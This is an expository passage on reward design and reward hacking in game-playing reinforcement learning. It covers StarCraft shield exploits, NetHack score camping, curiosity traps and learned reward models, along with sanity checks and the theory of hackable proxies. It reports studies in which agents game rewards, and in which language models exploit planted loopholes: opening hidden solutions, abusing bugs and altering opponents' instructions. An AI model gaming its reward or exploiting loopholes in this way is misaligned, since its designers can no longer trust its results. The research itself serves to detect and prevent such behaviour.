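A loop can also arise when the game undoes the agent's work. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit on one side. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also includes points for damage and kills. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the rewards as 1 for each point of health removed, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning.

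Units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that recover when nobody hits them for a while, and the reward also counted damage to shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers behind the challenge, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this. When they could have killed a Protoss unit, they let its shield recover and then shot the shield down again. If a shield holds 50 points, removing it four times earns as much as the bonus for winning. The agents can still get that bonus too if they kill the last enemy before time runs out.

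The total reward can reveal such a loop. According to *SMAClite* (2023), a lighter version of the challenge, the original scales its rewards so that a return should lie between 0 and 20, but the return can exceed 20 when enemies recover health and shields. Subtracting a point for each point of health or shields an enemy regains would remove this gain, just as subtracting leftward steps stops an agent from earning reward by pacing back and forth.

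The challenge also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This gives agents no intermediate rewards to collect repeatedly, but they can still find unintended ways to raise their reward. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the challenge, recalls that rewards rose in early experiments without reward shaping because the agents had learned to walk out of the area in which the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over their units and fought the battle for them. The researchers fixed this by changing how the program handled the boundary.

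### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a place or event that gives a fixed reward the first time the agent reaches it. Designers often number the checkpoints and reward the fourth only after the agent has reached the third. Returning to a checkpoint gives no further reward, so the return can't exceed the sum of all the checkpoint rewards, and the agent reaches that maximum only by completing the course. Under this rule, the boat would have received no reward for circling the lagoon a second time.

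Checkpoints also make the goal much faster to find. In the earlier example of 20 correct choices with three options each, a checkpoint after every five choices gives a random player its first reward about once in 243 attempts, instead of once in 3.5 billion. If the agent masters that stretch, it has the same one-in-243 chance of reaching the next checkpoint by random choices, and there are only four stretches in all.

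On a circuit, the checkpoints have to reset each lap so that the agent can collect them again. If crossing the starting line is enough to reset them, a boat can collect the same reward repeatedly by shuttling between the line and the nearest checkpoint. Requiring the boat to pass every checkpoint in order before a reset prevents this. A game with several lives also has to keep the record of collected checkpoints after a death. Otherwise an agent can collect the first few, die and collect them again, much as the Road Runner agents died to replay a high-scoring part of level 1. As with a reward for new squares, the agent should be able to see the record, in this case which checkpoint comes next.

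Rewarding each checkpoint only once and in order stops an agent from looping to collect more reward, but the checkpoints can still be in the wrong places. Suppose a designer of the fork level marks horizontal positions 5, 10 and 15 without noticing that the upper and lower routes both pass them. An agent on the upper route collects all three and reaches the wall, where the only remaining reward is the flag, 30 actions away. If the designer instead puts the checkpoints only in the lower corridor, the upper route earns nothing and the correct route earns a reward after five actions. This requires some knowledge of the correct route, but far less than the full map of path lengths needed for a true progress measure.

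If the agent must collect checkpoints in a strict order, missing one means it earns nothing from the later ones until it goes back, however well it plays. If the designer has overlooked a legitimate shortcut, the agent could even touch the flag without reward. Touching the flag should therefore earn a reward regardless of which checkpoints the agent has collected.

### Game score in NetHack

Many games have a score, which the designer can use as the reward instead of inventing one. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) includes a task that rewards the agent at each step with the increase in NetHack's score. Early in the game, this increase comes mostly from killing monsters and descending to new dungeon levels. An agent must do both to win, but it can kill many monsters without descending very far.

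*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that the competition drew 631 submissions, which the organisers ranked by number of wins, then by median score and then by mean score. No program came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. The organisers knew that score was a loose guide to winning. Human players who win average 6.98 million points, but the minimum score for a win is only 12,200, and some experts try to win with as few points as possible.

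In the competition mentioned earlier, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters. Hambro and colleagues found that some entries deliberately kept to the top of the dungeon, and that others ended a game once their score passed a certain value, to save time.

Using the median score encouraged this caution. Each game assigned the program a character, such as a sturdy Valkyrie or a feeble Tourist. A very high score with a Valkyrie raises the median no more than a score slightly above the middle, while keeping a Tourist alive a little longer can raise it. Staying near the surface protected weak characters from dangerous monsters but also meant finding less food, which probably contributed to the very high number of deaths by starvation. The winning program's median was 5,300 points, just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score.

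The agents can't have learned all of this camping in the early levels, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as learned. Hand-written programs took the top three places, and the best entry in the neural category combined a network with many hand-written rules. People chose much of the strategy in those programs, and they responded to the ranking much as a learning algorithm would. The problem was therefore the measure rather than any particular way of maximising it.

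An agent can have good reason to stay in the early levels, where it can kill weak monsters to prepare for strong ones. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) reports that the winning program, AutoAscend, stayed on the first dungeon level until its character had reached experience level 8 and then descended quickly. Staying becomes meaningless when the agent keeps collecting points without using its new strength to get further.

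Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had prioritized score over descending, and suggested that a future contest might reward a list of achievements, each acting as a checkpoint. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) keeps the score as the training reward but also reports a separate measure of progress towards winning, taken from the BALROG benchmark. Current depth alone would be a poor measure of progress, because a NetHack player sometimes has to backtrack or explore a side branch such as the Gnomish Mines.

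### The flowers in Pokémon Red

An agent gets a novelty reward when it reaches something it hasn't encountered before. The reward doesn't require a map or a list of achievements, which makes it attractive for large games such as Pokémon Red. In that role-playing game, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns its first badge.

Whidden, who trained an agent to play the game, described an early reward function to Dharna and colleagues. The program stored shrunken screen images and compared the current screen with them after each step. If no stored image was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

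At first this worked well, and the agent soon left the room where the game starts. But it then got stuck in a part of the first town that had animated water and flowers and people walking about. Their movements kept combining into screens that the program counted as new, so the agent could earn rewards more easily by watching them than by travelling to the next town.

Each screen earned a reward only once, which is the same rule that makes checkpoints safe. But the rule works only if the number of new things to find is limited, and ten moving objects with four possible pictures each can produce over a million different screens. Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments avoided this problem because they compared only the robots' final positions, which are limited in number.

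Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones before it counted as new. The agent stopped getting repeated rewards from the animations and began to explore the rest of the map. But the right threshold depends on the game. If it is too high, the agent gets no reward for finding a new room that resembles an old one. Dharna and colleagues also mention giving the agent a description of what is on the screen, such as "flowers", instead of the pixels. They warn that the agent might then find new ways to vary the description.

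### Curiosity and staying alive

A curiosity reward uses prediction instead of a collection of images. One network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent's reward is the size of the error. As the network trains on observations from a place, its errors there shrink until the agent gets almost no reward for going there.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros. The agents received no game score. They also weren't told when an episode ended, because that can reveal the goal. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to reach a high score.

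These agents learned to avoid death even though it only sent them back to the start of the game. They had seen the start so often that the network predicted it well, so returning there reduced their reward. In Breakout, the remaining bricks form a more complicated pattern the longer the player keeps the ball in play, while running out of lives restores the familiar wall. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) offers a similar explanation for an earlier agent that got through more than 30% of Mario's first level. An agent that gets killed sees only a small part of the game, where the reward soon runs out.

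Curiosity can therefore replace a survival reward without creating the same incentive to wait. An agent that stood at the edge of the corridor's pit would see an unchanging screen and soon earn almost nothing, but it could earn more by crossing and seeing something new. With enough training, Burda and colleagues' Mario agent discovered 11 levels.

The results in other games were mixed. Agents trained with the best version of the reward outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, although they never trained on the game score. The researchers suggest that game designers tend to reward players with new sights as they progress, so novelty and success often go together. Where they don't, a curious agent can do worse than a random one, as in the researchers' examples of Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

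Burda and colleagues let curiosity-driven agents control both paddles in two-player Pong. The rallies grew longer until they broke the emulator, the program that runs the game. After a certain number of steps, it began to cycle through background colours and ignored the controls. The researchers counted the long rallies as evidence that the agents had learned to play without a teacher. That is fair, since returning the ball takes skill. But a designer who wanted one side to win would see a loop in which both players keep the ball moving and neither gets closer to ending the game.

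Randomness is a more serious problem, because no amount of training makes a random event predictable. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Under the condition for a loop, the television can trap an agent because the reward per action for watching it never falls.

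A small weight limits how much such a loop can earn. Burda and colleagues added a curiosity reward to the game score at an untuned weight of 0.01 in a preliminary test on five Atari games with sparse rewards, and the score improved in four of them.

### Rewards for almost succeeding

Designers can also train a network, called a reward model, to learn the reward from people's judgements. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) did this for nine games. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model learned to assign a number to each screen so that the preferred clips had higher totals, and the agent trained on those numbers. The agent also learned from recordings of an expert player.

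In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how an agent from this study climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. The reward model rewarded standing on the rung because success usually follows soon after. In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and kept collecting reward without catching him.

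Marklund and colleagues attribute the ladder example to how people judge clips. Someone who prefers a clip that ends near the key may be thinking of what will happen next, but the reward model learns to assign reward to the position itself. This may not be the whole explanation, because most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments used a program that compared clips by the actual game score. When the preferred clip shows both the ladder and the key, the reward model may divide the credit between them.

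A small mistake of this kind can lead an agent to the worst possible average reward. Marklund and colleagues analyse an example with three states: a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount, say 100. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a low probability, say 1%. From the intermediate state, the agent can stay or move directly to the goal, which leads back to the common state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward model assigns the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. The cycle then earns 1.03 per step under this model, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step.

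The failure requires a goal that the agent can't reach often and a valuable intermediate state where it can stay. Any level that ends at the flag meets the first condition, because the agent can touch the flag only once per episode. The learned reward then creates the same kind of loop as the coin in the corridor.

Ibarz and colleagues found that continued human feedback helps prevent agents from exploiting a learned reward model. When they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent learned to exploit the model in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. They found no persistent exploitation when the annotator kept judging new clips during training, because an agent repeating a loop soon appears in the clips and the annotator can mark it down. However, the annotators tended to prefer clips in which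 the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, and this created "reward pits" where the agent repeated the same useless moves.

Sutton and Barto's textbook, which Marklund and colleagues quote, advises against rewarding subgoals, since an agent may achieve them without achieving the real goal. Potential-based shaping allows a compromise. The designer can use the learned estimate of closeness to success as a potential, so that the agent gains reward when the estimate rises and loses it when the estimate falls. Staying in a state with the highest estimate would then earn nothing, or slightly less than nothing with discounting.

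## Testing a reward function before and after training

Before training, a designer can catch many of the faults described so far by writing down some simple ways of playing the level, calculating what each one earns, and checking whether better play earns more. Other faults appear only in training, because the agent finds a behaviour that nobody thought of, and the designer has to record more than the return to notice them.

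### Ranking simple policies by hand

The list should contain the intended behaviour and the easiest alternatives to it: waiting at the start, pacing, dying at once, finishing as late as the cap allows and, if the level has a dead end, stopping there. It helps to rank them by preference before calculating their rewards, because it's easy to justify a ranking that matches the numbers after seeing them.

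Suppose a designer combines several of the rewards from earlier sections. The agent gets +0.1 for every action, +1 each time it gets further right than it has been before, −10 for dying and +50 for touching the flag. A second version subtracts 0.1 per action instead of adding it. The table gives the undiscounted returns. The fatal step into the pit counts as both an action and a new square.

| Behaviour | +0.1 per action | −0.1 per action |
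|---|---|---|
| Corridor: finish promptly | 72 | 68 |
| Corridor: finish on the last action | 90 | 50 |
| Corridor: wait at the start | 20 | −20 |
| Corridor: pace between squares 0 and 1 | 21 | −19 |
| Corridor: walk into the pit | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| Fork: finish promptly | 72 | 68 |
| Fork: go to the wall, turn back and finish | 74.6 | 65.4 |
| Fork: stay at the wall | 36 | −4 |

In the first version, the agent earns the most by delaying the finish, as it did under a plain survival reward with a finish bonus. On the fork level, it even earns more by visiting the dead end first than by going straight to the flag. After the sign of the smallest term is changed, finishing promptly earns the most on both levels, and an agent at the wall has a strong incentive to turn back.

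The designer should repeat the calculations with the agent's discount factor. In the first version, an agent next to the corridor's flag earns 51.1 points for the final step. Delaying that step by one action adds 0.1 points, but discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces the step's value by about 0.5 points, so the agent should finish at once. Delaying increases the discounted return only when γ is above about 0.998.

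Running the scripted policies through the actual game program is also safer than working from a description of the reward, because a phrase such as "new square" can be unclear about what the program counts. If the program counts the fork's two routes separately, the detour through the dead end earns 78.4 points even with the step penalty.

### Sanity checks from autonomous driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks of this kind in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely, in most cases asking the papers' authors for missing details.

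One check compares two outcomes that any sensible person would rank the same way, such as a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which researchers could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash a higher return.

The second version of the mixed reward also ranks dying above waiting in the corridor, where falling into the pit scores −2.8 and waiting at the start scores −20. This may be acceptable in a game, since an agent that keeps dying at the pit is at least trying to cross it. A designer who disagrees can raise the death penalty above 27.2 so that falling scores lowest.

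A further check asks how much risk a reward function makes worthwhile. The designer picks a safe outcome, a gamble that succeeds and a gamble that fails, and looks for the probability of success p at which gambling and playing safe earn the same on average:

safe return = p × (return if the gamble succeeds) + (1 − p) × (return if it fails)

Under the first version of the mixed reward, an agent at the edge of the pit gets 19.3 more points if it waits, 64.3 if it jumps the pit and then finishes promptly, and −8.9 if it falls. Jumping is worthwhile once the agent clears the pit about 39% of the time. Under the second version, the agent loses 9.1 points if it falls and 19.3 if it waits, so it should jump even if it is certain to fall. If the second version's death penalty were 30 instead of 10, the agent should jump only if it clears the pit more than 11% of the time.

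Knox and colleagues converted this probability into kilometres per collision. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have favoured driving over staying parked for a driver that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine papers dealt with a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply, but the gap is too large for these details to change the conclusion.

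A practical argument for such leniency is that a heavy collision penalty, like a heavy penalty for dying at the pit, can keep an untrained agent from trying at all. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves, or start from a policy that already drives fairly well. Either way, the final reward function still describes the task.

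The remaining checks look for these problems:

- rewards for a way of driving instead of for its results, which 13 of the 19 papers had (one rewarded staying near the centre of the lane);
- loopholes that trained agents exploit;
- outcomes that the reward function leaves out;
- outcomes that it counts twice;
- tuning by trial and error;
- incomplete descriptions of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode.

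*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, but objects that people can't do some of these checks by hand in a domain as complex as driving, particularly the search for unintended incentives. The same is true of a large game. Half a dozen scripted policies won't cover everything an agent might do, but they take almost no compute compared with a training run.

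### Putting a number on the ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of rankings into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which of two recorded plays is better, for many pairs, and the program checks which play in each pair earns the higher return. Without ties, the score is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

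so it runs from −1 to 1. Nobody has to write down the true reward function or train an agent first. The score also stays the same under potential-based shaping, provided that the plays have the same distribution of starting states.

A designer should look at which pairs disagree as well as how many, because two rewards can have the same score even when one's mistake matters more. Suppose a designer ranks the corridor policies, from best to worst, as prompt finish, late finish, waiting, falling. Both versions of the mixed reward get one of the six pairs wrong, so both score 0.67. The first version misorders the top two policies, which changes what the best agent does. The second misorders the bottom two, which a fully trained agent would never choose.

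The score did help people in a small experiment. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward function of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All 11 could see the returns their weights gave to pairs of recorded landings, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the other five. With such small groups, both averages are uncertain by almost 20 percentage points. Setting the weights was also slow, since participants changed them 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

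### What to record during training

The return alone can't show whether training is going well, because a fault in the reward function affects the return too. Suppose an agent trained on the first version of the mixed reward waits next to the flag until the last action and misses it in one episode out of ten. It earns 84.9 points on average, compared with 72 for an agent that always finishes promptly, so its return is higher even though it completes fewer episodes.

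The designer should therefore record the completion rate separately, along with the length of each episode, the actions per unit of progress and the number of actions that end in a state the agent has already visited. The table gives these figures for the two example levels.

| Behaviour | Finishes | Actions | Actions per new square | Actions ending on an old square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish promptly | Yes | 20 | 1 | 0 |
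| Finish on the last action | Yes | 200 | 10 | 180 |
| Wait at the pit | No | 200 | 29 | 193 |
| Pace between squares 0 and 1 | No | 200 | 200 | 199 |
| Walk into the pit | No | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay at the fork's wall | No | 200 | 12.5 | 184 |
| Turn back from the wall and finish | Yes | 46 | 2.3 | 13 |

(Progress here means the furthest horizontal position, while the last column treats the fork's two routes as different squares.)

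The designer can tell an early death from a perfect run, which looks equally efficient, by checking the completion rate and the episode length. Waiting and looping both last until the cap and produce hundreds of repeats, but the designer can distinguish them by counting the different squares the agent visited in its last 50 actions. The count is one for waiting and at least two for a loop. If a loop is earning reward, recording each reward term separately also shows one term growing while progress stands still.

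An agent in a dead end produces much the same numbers as one waiting at an obstacle. So if many episodes stop at the same position, the designer should check the map there to see whether the way forward leads over the obstacle or back to an earlier junction.

The designer needs the whole distribution of episode lengths because the average can mislead. If half the episodes end in a pit after 8 actions and half last until the 200-action cap, the average is 104 actions, but no episode is close to that length. In a game with moving enemies or animated scenery, exact states rarely repeat, so counting repeated positions on a coarse grid works better than counting repeated states.

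Recordings show behavior that the figures leave out, especially if the designer picks episodes at random rather than watching only the best ones. Some test episodes should use altered levels, because the CoinRun agents' fault was not visible on the levels they had trained on.

### Finding the cause

Once the records show a fault, Ng's Optimization Verification test can help tell a wrong optimum from a local one. Here, the test compares the agent's score with that of a scripted player that finishes, used in place of a human. If an agent trained with the step penalty ends every episode at the fork's wall, it earns −4, while the script that turns back earns 65.4, so the wall is a local optimum. Under the first version, an agent that dawdles next to the corridor's flag earns 90, while a script that finishes promptly earns 72, so the reward function is at fault.

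A complete run of a long game may be impossible to script. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded play that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. For example, cutting the 180 idle actions from the dawdler's episode lowers its return from 90 to 72.

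Another test is to start the agent near the flag, say on square 19, and train it from there for a while, since an agent that has never been there will act almost at random. If it learns to stand next to the flag, the reward function rewards waiting more than finishing. If it learns to touch the flag promptly, the reward for finishing is large enough, and whatever stops the agent is earlier in the level. The designer can then move the start back one square at a time until the agent gets stuck again.

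Comparing an agent with a script assumes that the agent could play as well as the script. Under the first version of the mixed reward, an agent that clears the pit only 30% of the time earns more on average by waiting at the edge than by jumping, although a perfect jumper would earn far more by jumping. It is fairer to compare the agent with a script that misses the jump as often as the agent does.

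After finding a wrong optimum, most designers adjust the reward and train again. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. This can fit the reward function to one learning algorithm and one length of training, so it may fail when either changes. Knox and colleagues accept such changes to the reward when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, or when watching the agent has changed the designer's view of what the task is.

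### Can a proxy be safe?

All these tests look for particular faults. A designer might hope for a proxy that can't go wrong at all, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when one exists. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

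where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two functions. A proxy is unhackable if no such pair exists, so that a change which raises the proxy return never lowers the true return.

Suppose the true reward in the corridor is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, and the proxy is the mixed reward with the step penalty. The proxy returns for three policies are 68 for finishing promptly, −2.8 for falling and −20 for waiting. Among these policies the proxy is unhackable because it never reverses the true reward's order, although it ranks falling above waiting and the true reward treats them as equal. Adding a policy that finishes in one episode out of ten and waits in the other nine makes the proxy hackable. This policy's average proxy return is −11.2, lower than the −2.8 for always falling, but its true return is 0.1, higher than the 0 for falling.

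By the main theorem, when the set contains all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two functions gives every policy the same return. This is because an average return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Random choices let the agent vary those frequencies smoothly, so any real difference between the two sets of weights makes the functions rank some pair of policies differently. The result still holds when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

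For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but they can be fragile. In the researchers' example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone is not, because that proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy only reverses the order of two terrible policies that no trained agent would use, as in the corridor example. A hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice, so the theorem is a reason to keep testing proxies rather than give up on them.

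### What happens as agents get stronger

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often proxy rewards cause problems. They built nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents of different strengths, mainly by varying the size of the neural network. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward, often while earning more proxy reward. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly when the network reached a certain size.

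In one traffic task, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks let a car from a side road merge onto the highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp permanently so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Testing only the small networks would not have revealed this problem.

One example of a survival reward comes from Riverraid, a game in which the player flies a plane along a river. The proxy rewarded agents for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Stronger agents did better on both, because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, which let them collect the survival reward without moving.

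Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even in tasks where the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated, including when the trained agent was playing. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported in detail performed close to chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used three of these tasks to support a less strict definition of reward hacking, which depends on a reference policy such as ordinary human play. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

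Whether an agent is hacking its reward depends on the reference it is compared with. If the reference is beginners who finish the corridor half the time, an agent that waits at the pit is hacking its reward, because it never finishes. If the reference is a random player that never finishes either, the same agent isn't hacking. An agent that delays and finishes on the last action isn't hacking under either reference, unless the true reward includes speed.

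The definition also suggests penalising the agent for visiting states that the reference policy rarely visits. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the true reward that depends on the proxy reward, the correlation and how far the agent departs from the reference policy. In the insulin task, the reference policy scored −72.6 and an agent trained on the proxy alone scored −599. With the best form of the penalty, the agent scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the penalty recovered only a small part of the possible improvement. Each result is for the penalty strength that worked best, and choosing that strength requires some measure of true reward, such as the completion rate for a game level. The proof also covers only agents that do things the reference policy sometimes does, so if the reference player never gets past the pit, the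 proof doesn't cover an agent that does.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and concludes from its theorem that an agent trained to optimality on the repaired reward can't perform worse than the reference policy.

A simpler precaution is to stop training before performance on the true goal starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised proxies of varying accuracy in thousands of small artificial worlds, many of them grids. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return first rose and then fell as the optimisation got stronger. In their geometric explanation, a moderately good proxy and the true reward at first improve in roughly the same direction. Then the agent reaches a limit on what is possible in the world and can only improve the proxy by moving along that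 limit, which may lead away from the true goal. A designer can save the policy at intervals and keep the one with the best completion rate rather than the highest proxy return.

### Planting loopholes on purpose

Researchers can't easily count how often agents exploit loopholes if they don't know where the loopholes are. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) solved this by planting loopholes in text-based games, such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi. Language models were given a set of files to explore while playing. Some files contained the solution, or code with a bug that the player could exploit. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug let the player put a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, a model could read or alter its opponent's instructions. A program automatically recorded every use of a planted loophole.

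They tested 12 models on 21 games, in runs of three games each. The models used a loophole in 17.2% of runs, averaged over the four kinds of loophole, with rates ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A good result on one kind did little to predict results on the others. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a bug in 28% of the runs that had one.

In further experiments with five models, harder games generally led to more hacking. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Three models also played series of ten Wordle games with memory of the earlier games, and a model that had used the loophole once almost always used it again.

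Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident, and the standard instructions didn't say whether the models could read other files. They separately report the win rate in games without hacking. A designer should likewise measure completion separately from return. But since the models hacked more often in hard games, that win rate excludes a larger share of the hard games and may make the models look more skilled than they are.

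The experiments tested models after training, but a designer can use the same idea on a game agent during training. The designer could add a reappearing coin to a test copy of the corridor and have a program count how often the agent collects it more than once. A count of zero would show only that the agent didn't exploit that loophole on that level.

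## Language models as game players

Most of the agents described so far began with random play and learned a game from its reward. A language model can play a game it has never trained on, because it has learned from text what walls, keys and arrows usually mean. It may still pace or circle, but this can be a habit that the game's reward did not cause.

### Where reward enters

A program called a harness connects the model to the game. It describes the current state in text, or sends an image of the screen, and lists the available actions. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, the harness carries out the action, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The model's only record of earlier play is what the harness includes in each message, often just the last few moves. With a record of four moves, the model could detect that it is stepping back and forth between two squares,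 but not that it has walked the same long circuit twice.

Reward can have two roles here. In training, a learning algorithm uses it to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. In a test, the weights stay fixed and people use the reward only to score the model. A model may pace in either case, but it can have learned to do so from this game's reward only in training.

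Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, described earlier, covers agents optimised for a proxy. In that strict sense, a model that paces in a game it never trained on isn't hacking the game's reward. The pacing may come from earlier training on other tasks, and rewriting the game's reward function won't change it unless someone then trains the model on the new version.

### The boat race gridworld

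In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) reduced the CoastRunners problem to a boat moving around a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point for every action and gains 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow. The researchers also kept a score hidden from the agent, equal to its clockwise movement minus its counter-clockwise movement.

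A lap takes eight actions and earns (4 × 3) − 8 = 4 points. Stepping onto one arrow square and back off it takes two actions and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so eight actions of pacing also earn 4 points. Over the full episode of 100 actions, racing and pacing both earn 50 points, but racing moves the agent 100 squares forward, while pacing leaves it where it started. The researchers tested two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both collected a high reward by moving back and forth instead of completing the race.

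Leike and colleagues point out that this reward isn't potential-based. A potential that depends only on the boat's position couldn't reward racing either, because it is the same at the start and end of a full lap. The simplest fix is to reward net movement by taking back the 3 points when the boat leaves an arrow square the wrong way. Stepping on and off an arrow square then loses 2 points, while a lap still earns 4.

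### Training language models on the boat race

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the 2017 gridworlds into text and halved the episode length to 50 actions. They trained four versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. In training, the model plays four episodes from the same start, and the learning algorithm, GRPO, makes the actions in the better-scoring episodes more likely.

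Trained models of every size learned to step back and forth on a single arrow square. The table gives average scores for the two largest trained models and for even larger models that the researchers tested without training them on the game.

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, before training | −24.2 | −23.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, after training | about 22 | about 0 |
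| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, before training | −35.2 | −28.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, after training | about 22 | about 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's visible reward by about 46 points and its hidden score by about 23. The two were almost equal before training and about 22 points apart afterwards. The hidden score rose only because the model stopped drifting backwards around the track. The model still made no net progress. The 14-billion-parameter runs show the same pattern, although the researchers stopped them early to save money, before training had fully settled.

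The visible reward doesn't make completing laps better than pacing. With 50 actions, both can earn at most 25 points. (Çağatan and Zhao give about 50 as the maximum, which fits the original 100 actions.) Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps almost perfectly and earned 24.1, hardly more than the trained models earned by pacing. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the pacing to poor exploration, saying that the models find a rewarding habit so quickly that they never try the better policy of completing laps. But if one of GRPO's four episodes had contained perfect laps and the others perfect pacing, all four would have scored the same, and GRPO would not have favored the laps. More exploration would not break that tie without a change to the reward function.

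The researchers tried several changes to training. They used an algorithm that gives credit to single actions, wrote prompts that encouraged exploration, showed the model ten past moves instead of two, and added a bonus for varied choices. None of these solved the problem, but they tested only the bonus on the boat race. There, a small bonus changed nothing, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent. They didn't report a version that subtracts points for moving backwards.

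The results without training need a different explanation. The prompt contained only the grid, the model's symbol and the four possible moves, so the models didn't know what earned reward. After action 36 of one episode, GPT-5-mini kept stepping between two squares, even though it noted the repetition in its written reasoning. On average, it still made about a lap and a half of net progress. Qwen3-235B-Instruct lost 20 points, while a model exploiting the arrows would have earned close to 25, which doesn't fit the paper's description of its score as a clear exploit. It did much better when told to complete laps, which suggests that much of the trouble was not knowing the task.

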